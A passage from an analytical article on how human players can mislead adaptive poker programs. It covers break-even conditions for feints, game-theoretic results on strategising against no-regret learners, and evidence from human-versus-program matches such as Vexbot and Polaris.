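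The agent in Case A can fall into the same trap after it corrects itself. If it best-responds again once the share of bluffs drops below a third, it goes straight from calling everything to folding everything. Billings describes such a program as swinging like a pendulum while a master stays one step ahead of it.

Two kinds of evidence can correct the agent's false impression. One is how often the human bets, which the agent can see without calling. He bet half the time while feigning timidity and now bets every time. If the agent counts bets over the whole match, the frequency takes 100 hands to reach the equilibrium level of 75%, and the human gains 25 pots in that time. If the agent looks only at recent hands, it could notice far sooner, because someone who bets half the time has only about a one in a thousand chance of betting ten times in a row. He can't avoid this by bluffing only a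 little more than before, because against an agent that always folds, he must bet more than 75% of his hands to average more than 0.75 pots per hand.

The agent can also call occasionally. If it calls one bet in 20 at random, it needs about 50 calls to outweigh the 25 unbeatable hands on its record. Those calls take 1,000 hands, during which the human gains about 225 pots. The same calls would cost the agent only 0.025 per hand against a player who really is timid. They help much more if the agent also gives less weight to old evidence.

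### When a feint breaks even

A fuller version of the earlier condition, m × g > n × c, covers all three cases. Let v be what the human would earn per hand without the feint. The feint costs him c₀ per hand before the agent adjusts and c₁ per hand afterwards, and the switch gains him g per hand, all measured against v. Suppose he feints for n₀ hands before the adjustment and n₁ after it, and then has m profitable hands. If the agent adjusts with probability p, the feint is profitable on average when

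p × (m × g − n₁ × c₁) > n₀ × c₀

The agent's memory determines m. Say the agent has seen N bets, a share f of them bluffs, and it will change its play when the share reaches t. After the switch, a share h of the bets it sees are bluffs. When it has seen K more bets, the overall share is (fN + hK)/(N + K). Setting this equal to t gives

K = N × (f − t)/(t − h)

If the agent sees r bets per hand after the switch, m is the smaller of K/r and the number of hands left in the match. In Case A, N is 50, f is ½, t is ⅓ and h is 0, so K is 25. Since r is ½, m is 50 hands, as found earlier. In Case C, r is 0, so only the end of the match limits m.

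| Feint | Agent | Cost of feint (pots) | Profitable hands | Net gain (pots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff everything, 100 hands | Watches, then always calls | 0 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Play backwards, 100 hands | Watches, then always calls | 25 | 100 | 0 |
| Bluff everything, 100 hands | Always calls from the start | 25 | 100 | 0 |
| Never bluff, 100 hands | Watches, then always folds; counts cards it sees | 0 | Rest of match | 0.25 per hand |
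| Never bluff, 100 hands | Watches, then always folds; counts bets | 0 | 100 | 25 |

A feint that loses no chips is worth trying even if the agent probably won't adjust, because the player has nothing to win back. If the feint does lose chips, the agent must be likely to adjust and the match must be long enough for the player to recover them.

The value of v matters a lot. Suppose the agent has a real flaw and calls 70% of bets while it watches. A human who never bluffs earns 0.85 pots per hand, while one who bluffs with everything earns only 0.65, so 100 hands of bluffing lose 20 pots compared with never bluffing. The human then recovers only 10.5 pots, from about 70 profitable hands each worth 0.15 more than honest play, so feigning recklessness is a bad idea against this agent. Never bluffing is both the best honest reply to this agent and the first half of the timid feint, so the human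 can exploit the flaw while setting up the deception.

### Recognising the adjustment

The human sees only whether the agent calls or folds. An agent that calls half the time will call five bets in a row about 3% of the time, so five straight calls are good evidence that it has started calling everything. A human who bluffs with every weak hand bets every hand, so he can get that evidence in five hands. A human who never bluffs bets only half his hands, so he needs about ten to see five folds. If the agent has already adjusted, waiting for the evidence costs the human who always bluffs about 1.25 pots and the one who never bluffs about 2.5.

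Switching too early costs no money in this game, because bluffing and checking are equally good against an agent still playing equilibrium. But it weakens the false record the human has been building.

It's easier to tell when to stop. Once the agent is calling everything, a single fold proves that it has changed again. If it has returned to equilibrium play, the human loses nothing by reacting slowly, but if it has started folding everything, each further hand without bluffs costs him 0.25.

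In real poker, the agent's adjustment can be visible in its raises too. In *Head Games*, Tapscott quotes the professional Vanessa Rousso on a player who raises every time the others fold to him. The obvious response is to re-raise him with weak cards, since she expects him to fold about 85% of his hands. But a third player who understands why she is re-raising can raise again with weak cards of his own. In a two-player game, the original raiser could do this himself by raising with every hand until the re-raises became frequent, and then raising back.

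After switching, the human can choose to exploit the agent less than fully. Billings notes that strong players often do this so that the opponent won't notice the weakness and fix it. In Case A, the human could keep bluffing with a quarter of his worthless hands instead of none. He would gain 0.125 pots per hand instead of 0.25, but the agent would take 100 hands to correct its play instead of 50, so he would still gain 12.5 pots. The change in his play would be less obvious to an agent that checks for sudden shifts.

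Ganzfried and Sun prove that an agent does only slightly worse than it expected if its model of its opponent is only slightly wrong. A deceiver who barely changes his play can therefore gain only a little on each hand, and he needs a long match to build up a large profit.

### Table image in human poker

A poker player's "table image" is the impression others have of their style, and "advertising" is paying to create a false one. Much of poker players' advice fits the break-even condition well.

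In *Controlling Your Image*, a Card Player magazine column, the former professional Roy Cooke describes using both feints on the same day. He first sat down with cautious players and folded nearly all his borderline hands for several rounds. Then he bet aggressively with weak hands and won several small pots without showing his cards. After a little more than an hour, he was ahead by $160 without having made a strong hand.

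He then moved to a wilder table and raised as much as he could with the jack and ten of hearts. When he missed his straight, he showed everyone the cards, which he rarely did. He played mostly solid poker after that, and says the loose players paid him off in several very large pots.

His column is an anecdote about one day, and $160 is only two of the larger bets in that game. He also can't know what he would have won with a different image. But his method is sound, because he used hands that were close to break-even anyway and says he gave up little to create the image. In *Projecting Yourself*, Cooke accepts that bad plays early in a session often earn back their losses through extra calls later, but he prefers profitable plays that look just as wild, such as bluffs that are worth making anyway, which he then shows playfully.

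Showing the cards makes the feint more effective. In Case A the agent sees only the 50 bets it calls. If the human also showed his cards after the other 50, and the agent recorded them, the correction would take 100 hands and the gain would double to 25 pots. After feigning timidity, he should keep his cards hidden instead. According to another Card Player column, a sudden bluff works well against someone who thinks you never bluff, and he won't find out unless you show him, so humans can fall into the folding trap too.

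In his column *First Impressions*, the psychologist Alan Schoonmaker (2004) makes a similar break-even argument, comparing advertising at the table with advertising by a business. He thinks a player who spends 15 big bets on it probably can't get them back, and one who plans to play for half an hour should spend nothing. In the single-bet game, it would take 60 profitable hands to recover 15 bets.

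A player can't profit from a false impression once the opponents who hold it have left the table. Zolotow (2011), in *Table Image*, thinks advertising is most useful in long sessions against the same people and is often wasted in tournaments, where players change tables. A two-player match against a program is close to ideal for advertising because the opponent stays the same, as long as the program keeps its memory of earlier play.

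Advice on whom to deceive conflicts. A 2009 Poker1 lesson by Diane McHaffie relays poker teacher Mike Caro's view that deception is usually unnecessary against loose, unsophisticated players because they won't notice it. Schoonmaker says to spend little on deceiving strong players because they look closely at how you play. The best victim is therefore observant enough to notice the false tendency but not suspicious enough to question it. Few people are like that, but an agent that counts actions and best-responds to the totals fits the description.

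Schoonmaker recommends making the false impression early because people give too much weight to what they see first, but agents that simply count actions don't have this bias. Starting early can still be right against an agent that watches before it adjusts, because the feint loses nothing until then.

### What the human has to know about the agent

The human first needs to know what the agent records. If the agent ignores revealed cards, bluffing with every hand can fool it only by raising the betting frequency it records, and this changes how long the agent takes to correct itself. In Case A, an agent that counted all 100 bets would need 100 hands after the switch, instead of 50.

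The strong player also needs to know when the agent starts adjusting. The same feint gains 12.5 pots against an agent that watches for 100 hands before adjusting, and nothing against one that adjusts at once. If the second agent also forgets old hands, the player can lose money. He can learn some of this from the agent's calls and folds, but he may lose money on the feint while he does.

Finally, he needs to know how strongly the agent responds and how long it remembers. Billings thought that a best-response program's beliefs were rather obvious to a master. That may be true of a program that jumps between calling everything and folding everything. The neural network in *AlphaExploitem* is harder to predict. The human can't put the network's memory into the formula for K, so he would have to try feints and see how it responded.

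Ahmadi and colleagues show that a human can learn to deceive an agent by trial and error if he has a list of learning rules the agent might be using and the list includes the right one. He tries a deceptive sequence designed for each rule and uses the profitable ones increasingly often. Their method assumes that he has a neutral move that loses him nothing, which he can repeat to clear the agent's memory between attempts. Poker has no such move, because the forced bets make even folding cost money. A failed feint therefore stays in the agent's records when he tries the next one.

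## When misleading a learner pays: results from repeated games

Whether a feint was profitable in the single-bet game depended on how the agent learned, but those results came from testing particular feints against particular agents. Game theorists have studied the more general question of how much a player can gain over honest play if he knows exactly how his opponent learns and chooses the best sequence of moves. The answer depends mostly on whether the game is zero-sum and whether the learner changes its play abruptly or gradually.

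### Learners that count

Ahmadi and colleagues study what they call count-based learners, which choose their next move using only the number of times the opponent has made each move so far. The order of the moves does not matter, except that a learner with limited memory drops the oldest ones.

The best-known example is follow-the-leader, which Ahmadi and colleagues call empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. In each round, the learner plays the move that would have earned the highest total against all the opponent's past moves. This is the right method against an opponent who draws every move from the same distribution.

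The deception bonus is how much more a player can win with the best sequence of moves against such a learner than with the best fixed strategy announced in advance. In a zero-sum game, the best strategy to announce is an equilibrium strategy, so the bonus is whatever the player wins above the game value.

Follow-the-leader can lose every round, even in a game as simple as matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and the learner wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The value of the game is 0. Suppose the learner shows heads whenever it has seen equal numbers of heads and tails. The human shows tails and wins. The learner has now seen one more tail than heads, so it shows tails, and the human wins again with heads. The counts are now equal again, so the human can repeat this forever.

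### Games with no bonus and games with a large one

Deception is useless against a learner whose best move is the same whatever the human does. In an example from Ahmadi and colleagues, the human would earn 10 if the learner ever made its other move, but no history of play can make it do so, and the human earns only 1 a round.

In other games, the bonus grows in proportion to the number of rounds. One example is matching pennies with a third move for the learner, which earns the learner a small, certain profit and the human nothing. Follow-the-leader plays this safe move whenever the human has played heads and tails equally often. A human who alternates between heads and tails still earns 1 every second round, while the best strategy he could announce earns him 0.

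Sometimes the human has to accept a bad round to get a good one. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a game in which one of the human's moves never earns anything. If he avoids it, he earns 1 every round. If he alternates it with his other move, the learner responds to the worthless move just as he switches away from it, so he collects a jackpot every second round. The bonus from this apparent feint is close to zero, because he could collect the jackpot almost as often by announcing that he will choose between the two moves at random, with odds very slightly in favour of the worthless one.

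To find the typical bonus against follow-the-leader, Ahmadi and colleagues generated 500 games for each setting, with random payoffs between −1 and 1. The average bonus was always low in games where the players' interests partly coincide, and much larger in zero-sum games. In zero-sum games it increased with the number of moves available, and it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

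This result seems bad for a poker agent, since two-player poker is zero-sum, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the profit came from deception and how much from prediction. Follow-the-leader is completely predictable, and a human who knows his opponent's next move in a zero-sum game can usually beat the game value without misleading anybody. An agent that randomises is much harder to predict.

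### Why a no-regret learner loses little

A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned over the same rounds by playing the best fixed strategy. A no-regret learner's average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Follow-the-leader is not a no-regret learner in matching pennies. It loses all T rounds, while always showing heads would have broken even, so its regret is T, or 1 per round.

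In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret for the learner limits how much the human can gain by deceiving it. Let V be the value of the game to the human and R the learner's regret after T rounds.

1. Combine all the human's play into one average strategy. Any fixed strategy for the learner would have conceded exactly as much against T rounds of this average as against the actual sequence.
2. No strategy guarantees the human more than V per round. The learner therefore has some fixed strategy that holds the average strategy to V or less, which would have conceded at most T × V in total.
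3. The learner conceded R more than its best fixed strategy did. The human's total is therefore at most T × V + R.

The limit doesn't depend on when the human makes each move, so no sequence of feints and switches can beat it. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves this for every constant-sum game, in which the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number. The human can guarantee T × V by playing an equilibrium strategy, so deception can add at most R.

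Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights, is a standard no-regret learner. It plays each strategy with a probability proportional to e^(η × total), where the total is what that strategy would have earned so far and η sets how strongly the learner reacts. If η suits the length of the match, the regret is at most

r × √(T × ln N / 2)

where r is the difference between the highest and lowest payoff in a round and N is the number of strategies. With 800 rounds, two strategies and payoffs from −1 to 1, the limit is 2 × √(800 × 0.693 / 2), or about 33 units. That is about 0.04 a round. Luck alone gives 800 even bets of one unit a standard deviation of about 28 units, so even a deceiver who gained the full 33 could easily finish behind.

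A human who knows the learner's rule can get a good part of this. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) identifies two sources of profit above the game value. The first needs no deception, because the human plays an equilibrium strategy and profits while the learner is still finding out which of its own moves are bad. This profit is proportional to 1/η, so it is larger against a slow learner. The second comes from alternating between strategies so that the learner always reacts too late. It is proportional to η × T, so it is larger against a fast learner. The learner does best by balancing the two, which leaves the human a profit proportional to √T.

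*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that a human who knows the update rule can still make a profit of order √T when random errors disturb the learner's totals. But this profit becomes negligible per round in a long match.

### Staying near the threshold

The single-bet game shows how much gradual adjustment matters. Suppose for now that the agent sees the human's cards after every hand, even when the agent folds.

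Let S be what the agent would have gained so far by calling every bet instead of folding. S goes up by 2 for every bluff and down by 1 for every bet with the unbeatable hand. A follow-the-leader agent calls when S is above zero and folds otherwise.

The human knows his own cards, so he can keep the same score. When S is above zero, he stops bluffing, and S gradually falls. When S is zero or below, he bluffs with every worthless hand, and S rises by half a point per hand on average. The score therefore keeps returning to zero. In both cases he earns 1 pot per hand, which is 0.25 pots more than he would earn from equilibrium play. That adds up to 200 extra pots over 800 hands, and he never has to lose money on a feint.

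Over the whole match, about a third of the player's bets are bluffs, exactly as in equilibrium. The agent accurately records how often he bluffs but still loses the maximum on every hand. More data won't fix this, because the agent changes its play completely in response to a tiny difference in the score.

Now replace follow-the-leader with Hedge. The agent calls with probability

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−ηS))

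and the best η for 800 hands is about 0.042. It calls half the time when S is 0 and 60% of the time when S is 10. The human's best reply gains half the distance between q and ½. If he tracks the threshold as before, S stays about 1.5 points from zero on average, and he gains about 0.008 pots per hand. His profit over 800 hands falls from 200 pots to about 6.

The human could try pushing the score further away before exploiting it. To make the agent call 80% of the time, he needs a score of about 33. He can only get there by bluffing heavily while the agent is already calling more than half his bets, and he loses about as much on those bluffs as he wins back later. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove a general version of this in *No Coin Left Behind*. If play changes continuously instead of in separate rounds, the human's total winnings depend only on where the learner's scores start and end.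 In real play, he keeps only the small profit from the learner reacting one round late.

The gradual agent still exploits real weaknesses. If the human never bluffs, the agent folds to about nine bets in ten after 100 hands. Over 800 hands, the human earns about 417 pots, compared with 600 against an agent that always plays equilibrium. The gradual agent therefore gains about 183 pots against a player who never bluffs, and gives up about 6 to a deceiver who knows exactly how it works. Real poker is more complicated than this game, so feints remain a concern there.

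### What weakens the protection at a real table

Hedge has to know what each of its options would have earned, but a poker agent that folds doesn't find out whether the human was bluffing. Research on misleading learners often assumes that the learner has this information. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022), for example, requires that after each round both players can work out what any other strategy would have earned them. An agent can get by with less information if it still calls occasionally and gives each call more weight. If it calls one bet in ten, for example, it counts each result ten times. Its estimates are then right on average but noisy. Exp3, a standard learner that sees only the result of the move it made, has a limit of about 94 units in the 800-round example, instead of 33.

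The number of strategies is a bigger problem. A complete poker strategy specifies what to do in every situation, so D separate two-way decisions produce 2^D strategies, and the limit for Hedge grows with √D. At 100 decisions, the 800-round limit is 333 units. At about 580 decisions it reaches 800 units, the most anyone could lose in a game with a value of 0, so the guarantee is useless. Texas hold'em has far more decisions.

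An agent can avoid this by choosing among a few prepared strategies, as Bard and colleagues' program does. With five strategies over 800 rounds, the limit on its regret is about 51 units, if it can estimate what each strategy would have earned. But low regret means only that the agent does nearly as well as the best of the five. One of them should be an equilibrium strategy, so that the agent doesn't fall far below the game value.

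These limits also scale with the size of the bets. If players can win or lose 100 big blinds in a hand, each unit is worth 100 big blinds. A limit of 33 units is then about 4 big blinds per hand, far more than a strong program usually wins.

Short matches give weaker protection per hand because the learner has less time to recover. With two strategies, the limit is 0.12 units per hand over 100 hands, 0.04 over 800 and 0.01 over 10,000. A human can also split a long match into short ones by returning under new names. If the agent starts from scratch each time, ten matches of 80 hands have a combined limit of about 105 units, compared with 33 for one match of 800.

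In games for money, the house usually takes a fee, called the rake, from the pot. A fixed fee per hand doesn't change the argument above, because the players' results still add up to a constant. If the fee is a percentage of the pot, the total depends on the size of the pot. Low regret then still keeps the agent's result close to what it could guarantee itself, but no longer limits what the human can win.

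The rake, the fee the house takes, probably matters more because it makes safe play unprofitable. An agent that would otherwise break even loses the amount of the fee. Paterson and Sanders's program, for example, had to exploit other players' mistakes just to cover the site's fee. An agent that must do this has more reason to rely on its model of its opponents. The fee also reduces the deceiver's profit, especially if he has taught the agent to call every bet, because he then wins large pots and pays a percentage of each.

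With more than two players, the agent's guarantee is much weaker. A no-regret learner can treat all its opponents as one, so it still does nearly as well as it could guarantee if they all worked together against it, but in poker that could be far below its fair share. Extra players are also a problem for the deceiver. If he loses money to make the agent call too much, everybody at the table can profit from its calls.

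### Games that are not zero-sum

The zero-sum theory does not cover poker with a percentage rake or a third player. In those games, a learner's low regret does not always prevent an opponent from gaining a bonus by misleading it that grows with the length of the match.

Deng and colleagues first establish a lower bound on what the human can earn. In nearly any two-player game, he can earn almost as much per round against a no-regret learner as he would by announcing his best fixed strategy, even if he doesn't know which learning rule it uses. He plays a strategy very close to that one every round and waits for the learner to find its best response.

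This floor disappears when he faces more than one learner. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners settle on a pair of moves that suits them both and gives the human 0 a round, although another pair would suit them equally well and give him 1. In a second example, the learners cycle through three pairs of moves, and he loses an average of a third of a unit per round. Neither example involves deception, since the human has only one move and the learners' behavior just happens to hurt him. D'Andrea's results cover one human against several learners, so they provide little evidence about several humans against one agent.

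Deng and colleagues then find that in some games, against what they call mean-based learners, the human can beat the announced strategy by an amount proportional to the number of rounds, T. A mean-based learner plays a move with probability at most γ whenever that move's total payoff so far trails another's by more than γ × T, where γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. Hedge and the usual versions of Exp3 are mean-based.

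*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) describes a game in which a human profits by misleading a learner. The human first spends many rounds making one of the learner's moves look good, until its total payoff is well ahead of the others. He neither earns nor loses money in these rounds, whereas in a zero-sum game he would lose money while the learner's move was doing well. He then changes his own play, and each round earns him 1 and reduces that move's lead by one point. The learner keeps playing the move until the lead is gone, and the human starts again with another move.

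Deng and colleagues prove that learners with only two moves are safe from this. The agent in the single-bet game can only call or fold, so if it is a no-regret learner, even a percentage rake wouldn't give the human a bonus that keeps growing as the match goes on. This guarantee doesn't extend to agents that can also raise.

A stronger kind of learner, one that keeps its swap regret low, is safe in all two-player games of this type. The human can't earn noticeably more per round against it than he could by announcing his strategy. Ordinary regret compares the learner's whole record with one fixed move. Swap regret compares each move the learner made with the alternatives, using only the rounds in which it made that move. So an agent facing feints would notice that calling was profitable early in the match and unprofitable later only if it also folded at different times from when it called.

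Low swap regret is both sufficient and necessary for safety when the learner might have to play any game. Mansour and colleagues show that it is necessary. If a learner has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, they can construct a game in which the human earns R/2 more against that learner than he would by announcing his best strategy.

Mansour and colleagues also study games in which the learner has private information, which are closer to poker. They give an example where the learner runs a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each possible piece of information, such as each hand of cards, and the human still earns a bonus in proportion to the number of rounds. Their solution is to consider swapping whole plans, where a plan specifies a move for every possible hand. This works, but its running time grows with the number of plans. Hold'em has 1,326 possible two-card starting hands,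 so with three moves for each there are 3^1326 plans, a number with more than 600 digits. In their model, only the learner has private information, while in poker the human has hidden cards too.

### Does computational hardness protect the agent?

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the best sequence of moves against a learner that uses follow-the-leader is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games, so nobody is likely to find a method that works quickly in every case. Getting within any constant factor of the best total is also NP-hard.

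But the games in their proof look nothing like poker. Each one encodes a logic puzzle in its payoffs, and the human's moves set the puzzle's variables to true or false. He collects a jackpot larger than all his other possible winnings combined only if he solves the puzzle. In another example, which isn't zero-sum, the human has only five moves and must play them in exactly the right proportions for 12,900 rounds before he can collect anything. A poker player, by contrast, can win a pot on any hand. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether the problem is still hard in zero-sum games whose payoffs are whole numbers that stay small compared with the number of rounds.

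In October 2026, *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* extended the hardness result to a wide class of mean-based learners in games that aren't zero-sum. Unless P = NP, no fast method can always get within a fixed loss per round of the best sequence, even if the human can randomise. The proof again uses specially built games, which grow with the length of the match. The fixed loss is small, at most 1/48 of the largest payoff. In the games where deception works well, the best sequence earns at least about four times that loss, so the theorem doesn't rule out a human getting three quarters of the best total.

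For two-player zero-sum games, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that the problem is easy if the learner has low regret. The human just plays the best response to the learner's current strategy in every round. This earns at least the game value, and no other way of playing can beat it by more than the learner's regret. In this case, the agent's low regret protects it by leaving the human little to win.

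A human player doesn't need the best sequence. Threshold tracking, in which he simply bluffs when the agent is folding and stops when it is calling, earns the maximum against follow-the-leader in the single-bet game. In a bigger game, he could restrict himself to two styles of play. Ahmadi and colleagues' exact method for finding the best sequence needs about five million steps for two human moves, two agent moves and 800 rounds, which a computer can do almost instantly. The resulting sequence might be far from the best deception in the full game, but it would still be profitable if the two styles were well chosen and he knew how the agent learns.

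Not knowing the agent's rule is a more serious obstacle. In Ahmadi and colleagues' trial-and-error method, the human has one deceptive sequence for each rule on his list of candidates. If the agent remembers m rounds, the human uses the first m rounds of each sequence to fill the agent's memory and the next m rounds to profit from it.

The method guarantees about half of the best possible total, minus an amount proportional to √(number of rules × m × T). This guarantee can be weak in a zero-sum game because it requires all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. The human has to add a constant to every payoff to make them all positive, and half of the new total can be less than he would get by playing equilibrium.

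Learning may also take too long. With ten possible rules, a memory of 20 rounds and a match of 800 rounds, the amount to subtract is 400, assuming the constant of proportionality is 1. Half of the best total is at most 400, so the method guarantees nothing. In a match of 80,000 rounds, the amount to subtract is 4,000, and half of the best total could be as much as 40,000. A human who has to play against the agent to discover how it learns may therefore need a match far longer than most people would sit through.

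## What human matches and computer tournaments show

Professionals have played poker programs in matches of 290 to 120,000 hands. Such a match is good evidence about feints only if the program was adapting, the human was trying to mislead it, and the result was too large to be luck. In most of the famous matches, the program was not adapting and the human was not trying to mislead it. In nearly all the short ones, the result could have been luck.

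### How many hands it takes to detect an edge

Billings puts the typical spread of results in limit hold'em at about 6 small bets per hand. After N hands, luck therefore gives a player's average result a standard error of 6/√N. Suppose his true edge is e small bets per hand, and he wants an 80% chance of a result that luck would produce less than 5% of the time. He needs to play about

N = (2.8 × 6 / e)²

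hands. The 2.8 is the 1.96 standard errors required for significance plus another 0.84 to raise the chance of reaching it from 50% to 80%.

| True edge (small bets per hand) | Hands needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,100 |
| 0.2 | 7,100 |
| 0.1 | 28,000 |
| 0.05 | 113,000 |
| 0.02 | 706,000 |

Billings guessed that a master could sustain an edge of 0.2 small bets per hand or more against his group's early equilibrium programs. That would be a huge advantage, but confirming it would still take about 7,000 hands, because luck alone gives the total won or lost over 500 hands a standard deviation of 134 small bets.

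Organisers can reduce the luck by running duplicate matches. Two humans play two copies of the program in separate rooms, with the cards reversed, and each side adds up its results. In one 2007 session, one professional won 157 small bets while his partner lost 249.5. The first professional had much better cards, so only the pair's combined loss of 92.5 small bets is a measure of skill. Some luck remains, because two people with different styles will play the same cards differently.

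### Loki's opponents found real patterns

Loki, an early program from the University of Alberta, played hold'em against people on an internet chat network in the late 1990s, with no real money at stake. Billings, Papp and colleagues (1998) report in *Opponent Modeling in Poker* that it did quite well at first, until some opponents noticed patterns in its play and changed their strategies to exploit them.

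Billings and colleagues describe these games as their initial experience with the program and as a reason for giving it an opponent model. The version that people figured out was apparently not adapting to them, so they had no model to corrupt. They exploited weaknesses that were already there, although a successful feint can sometimes produce the same results.

The improved Loki kept a weight for each of the 1,081 pairs of cards that an opponent could hold after the first three shared cards. Whenever the opponent bet, called or folded, it raised the weights of the hands he would typically play that way and lowered the others. It began with default assumptions about how people play, but after 20 observations it relied entirely on its record of the opponent's play, which a deceiver could have filled quickly.

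In a simulated ten-player game with bets of $2 and $4, one copy of the adaptive version played nine copies of a basic version for 100,000 hands. It finished about $5,000 ahead, or 5 cents a hand. Against people online, the versions with and without the new model both won consistently. Billings and colleagues could not tell whether the model helped, because the results varied too much with luck and with who was playing.

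The Loki paper warns that a strong player may try to look very conservative early in a session and exploit that image later. The researchers had not yet studied opponents who change their strategy over time, so the warning comes from poker experience and not from Loki's results.

### Vexbot against people

Vexbot, the best-response program Billings thought could fall into a folding trap, adapted during its matches. For each sequence of bets, it recorded how strong the opponent's hand was whenever he had to show it. Older observations gradually lost weight. With the setting Billings uses as an illustration, the last 20 observations of a situation carry 64% of the total weight.

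Two-player limit hold'em has 6,561 betting sequences that end in a showdown for each player, so most of them come up rarely. Vexbot therefore also used observations from similar sequences. Its coarsest grouping classified sequences only by the total number of raises, which gave nine classes. Sharing observations let Vexbot learn from fewer hands, but a false impression planted in one situation could then affect its play in others, including some with larger pots.

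Billings reports four matches against people. The standard errors below come from his figure of 6 small bets per hand.

| Opponent | Vexbot's result (small bets per hand) | Hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −0.022 | 3,739 | 0.10 |
| Intermediate | +0.136 | 1,507 | 0.15 |
| Intermediate | +0.440 | 821 | 0.21 |
| Intermediate | +0.371 | 773 | 0.22 |

Vexbot's loss to the expert is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. Taken together, the three intermediate players lost 0.275 small bets per hand, about two and a half standard errors from zero, so Vexbot was probably better than they were. Billings himself calls the results anecdotal.

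He also found that Vexbot's win rate rose markedly after the first 200 to 400 hands. A successful feint should produce the opposite pattern, with the program doing well at first and worse once its opponent stops feigning weakness. This suggests that these opponents were not deceiving Vexbot, though a few hundred hands are too few to be confident about the timing. The matches therefore don't test Billings's claim that a master could stay one step ahead of the program, which is an expert's judgement about how it works.

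*Opponent Modelling and Search in Poker* (Schauenberg, 2006) describes an adaptive program closely related to Vexbot. Schauenberg's program became a major part of Poki-X, which lost to the professional Phil Laak in Las Vegas in July 2005. But the match lasted only 290 hands, and luck alone gives the result a standard deviation of about 102 small bets over that many hands. Schauenberg ran no other tests against people, partly because few of them would play enough hands to give a reliable result.

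Schauenberg's tests against other programs suggest that Laak would hardly have needed a feint. Schauenberg's program was behind after 5,000 hands in all three of its matches against PsOpti4, a fixed program designed to approximate equilibrium play. He thought that an adaptive program would have to form a useful model within about 100 hands to compete with the best players. His own program may have had little time in 290 hands to learn anything, whether accurate or misleading.

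Some of the adaptive program's success against PsOpti4 came from a bug in PsOpti4. In an earlier set of three 40,000-hand matches, the adaptive program won an average of 0.165 small bets per hand against the version with the bug. Against the corrected version, it lost 0.0086 small bets per hand, which is small enough to be luck. Schauenberg lists opponents who change strategy as a problem for future work.

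### People often can't tell whether a program is learning

Players' own accounts are unreliable evidence because players sometimes think a program is adapting when it isn't. One experienced player lost a 1,000-hand match to an early Alberta program and remarked that "the bot has me figured out now". The program had no opponent model and played the same strategy against everybody.

Gautam Rao, a leading online professional, played more than 7,000 hands against PsOpti1, another fixed program. He was losing by about 200 small bets after 3,700 hands, so he stopped to reconsider and then played less aggressively. He won 600 small bets over the next 1,100 hands, although he credited some of this to good cards. He could test the program methodically for weaknesses because he knew it would not adapt to exploit his tests.

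Rao finished ahead by about 0.05 small bets per hand, with a standard error of 0.07, which Billings accepts isn't conclusive. Even if Rao's improvement was real, it came from learning about a program that didn't adapt to his play. The match shows how an expert might study an agent before trying to deceive it, but an adaptive agent would be modeling the expert during the same hands.

### Polaris in 2007

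The First Man-Machine Poker Championship, held in Vancouver in July 2007, is the best documented early match of this kind. Laak and Ali Eslami, another professional, played four duplicate sessions of limit hold'em against Polaris, a collection of programs from the University of Alberta. Each man played about 500 hands per session. A margin of 25 small bets or less counted as a draw.

*Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2007) describes what the humans faced each time. The last column gives the result according to DIVAT, which evaluates the players' decisions to filter out some of the luck.

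| Session | What Polaris used | Polaris's result (small bets) | DIVAT estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Mr. Pink", a fixed near-equilibrium strategy | +7 | +5 |
| 2 | "Mr. Orange", a fixed aggressive strategy | +92.5 | +126 |
| 3 | Teams of three strategies, with switching | −82 | +83 |
| 4 | Mr. Pink again | −57 | +57 |

Only the third session tested an agent that adapted. The researchers had used the first day's hands to pick promising strategies from ten candidates. During play, Polaris used the UCB algorithm to choose among three of them against each player, based on their results. Laak faced a near-equilibrium strategy and two counter-strategies with limited exploitability. Eslami faced Mr. Pink, Mr. Orange and another near-equilibrium strategy. Both men knew the team would adapt to them.

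Because of a bug in its strategy switching, Polaris learned only from hands that reached a showdown and could change strategy only after those hands. If either side kept folding, Polaris could keep using a poor strategy for a long time. In principle, a human who knew this could have lost a few showdowns to the strategy he most wanted to face and then avoided further showdowns. Johanson doesn't suggest that Laak or Eslami knew about the bug, and he says the limits on how much each strategy could lose reduced the damage.

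Laak won 145.5 small bets in that session and Eslami lost 63.5, which put the professionals ahead by 82. This does not clearly show that they outwitted a learning program, because the DIVAT estimate has Polaris winning the session by 83. Both figures are imprecise. The humans' overall lead was 39.5 small bets across about 4,000 hands, and the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* reports no statistically significant difference in skill between the teams.

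The sessions are more informative about how uncertainty affects a human. In the first one, Eslami wondered aloud whether his opponent was learning from him or would ignore his mistakes. Johanson concluded that even the "threat" of learning was useful to the program. By the fourth session, the humans knew they were facing Mr. Pink again and that it would not adapt. Johanson suspects they would have done worse without this information.

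A deceiver can also be hurt by misjudging whether a program adapts. He may lose chips on a feint that cannot work because the program is fixed, or reveal his real habits while testing an adaptive program that he believes is fixed.

An agent's aggression can be another obstacle to feigning weakness. To make Mr. Orange aggressive, Johanson calculated its strategy for a version of the game in which the winner of each pot received a bonus of about 7%. Mr. Orange bet more often but remained hard to exploit, and Laak likened it to a "cocaine-driven maniac with an ax". Johanson points out that bigger pots make it more expensive for a human to play badly while looking for weaknesses. A feint that requires bad play would become more expensive for the same reason.

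After the second session, he and Eslami suggested that Mr. Pink and a slightly less aggressive Mr. Orange would make a strong team. They said they would not know whether a bet came from Mr. Orange's aggression or from a strong hand held by Mr. Pink. This difficulty doesn't depend on learning, since a program that switched between the two at random would also create it.

### Polaris in 2008

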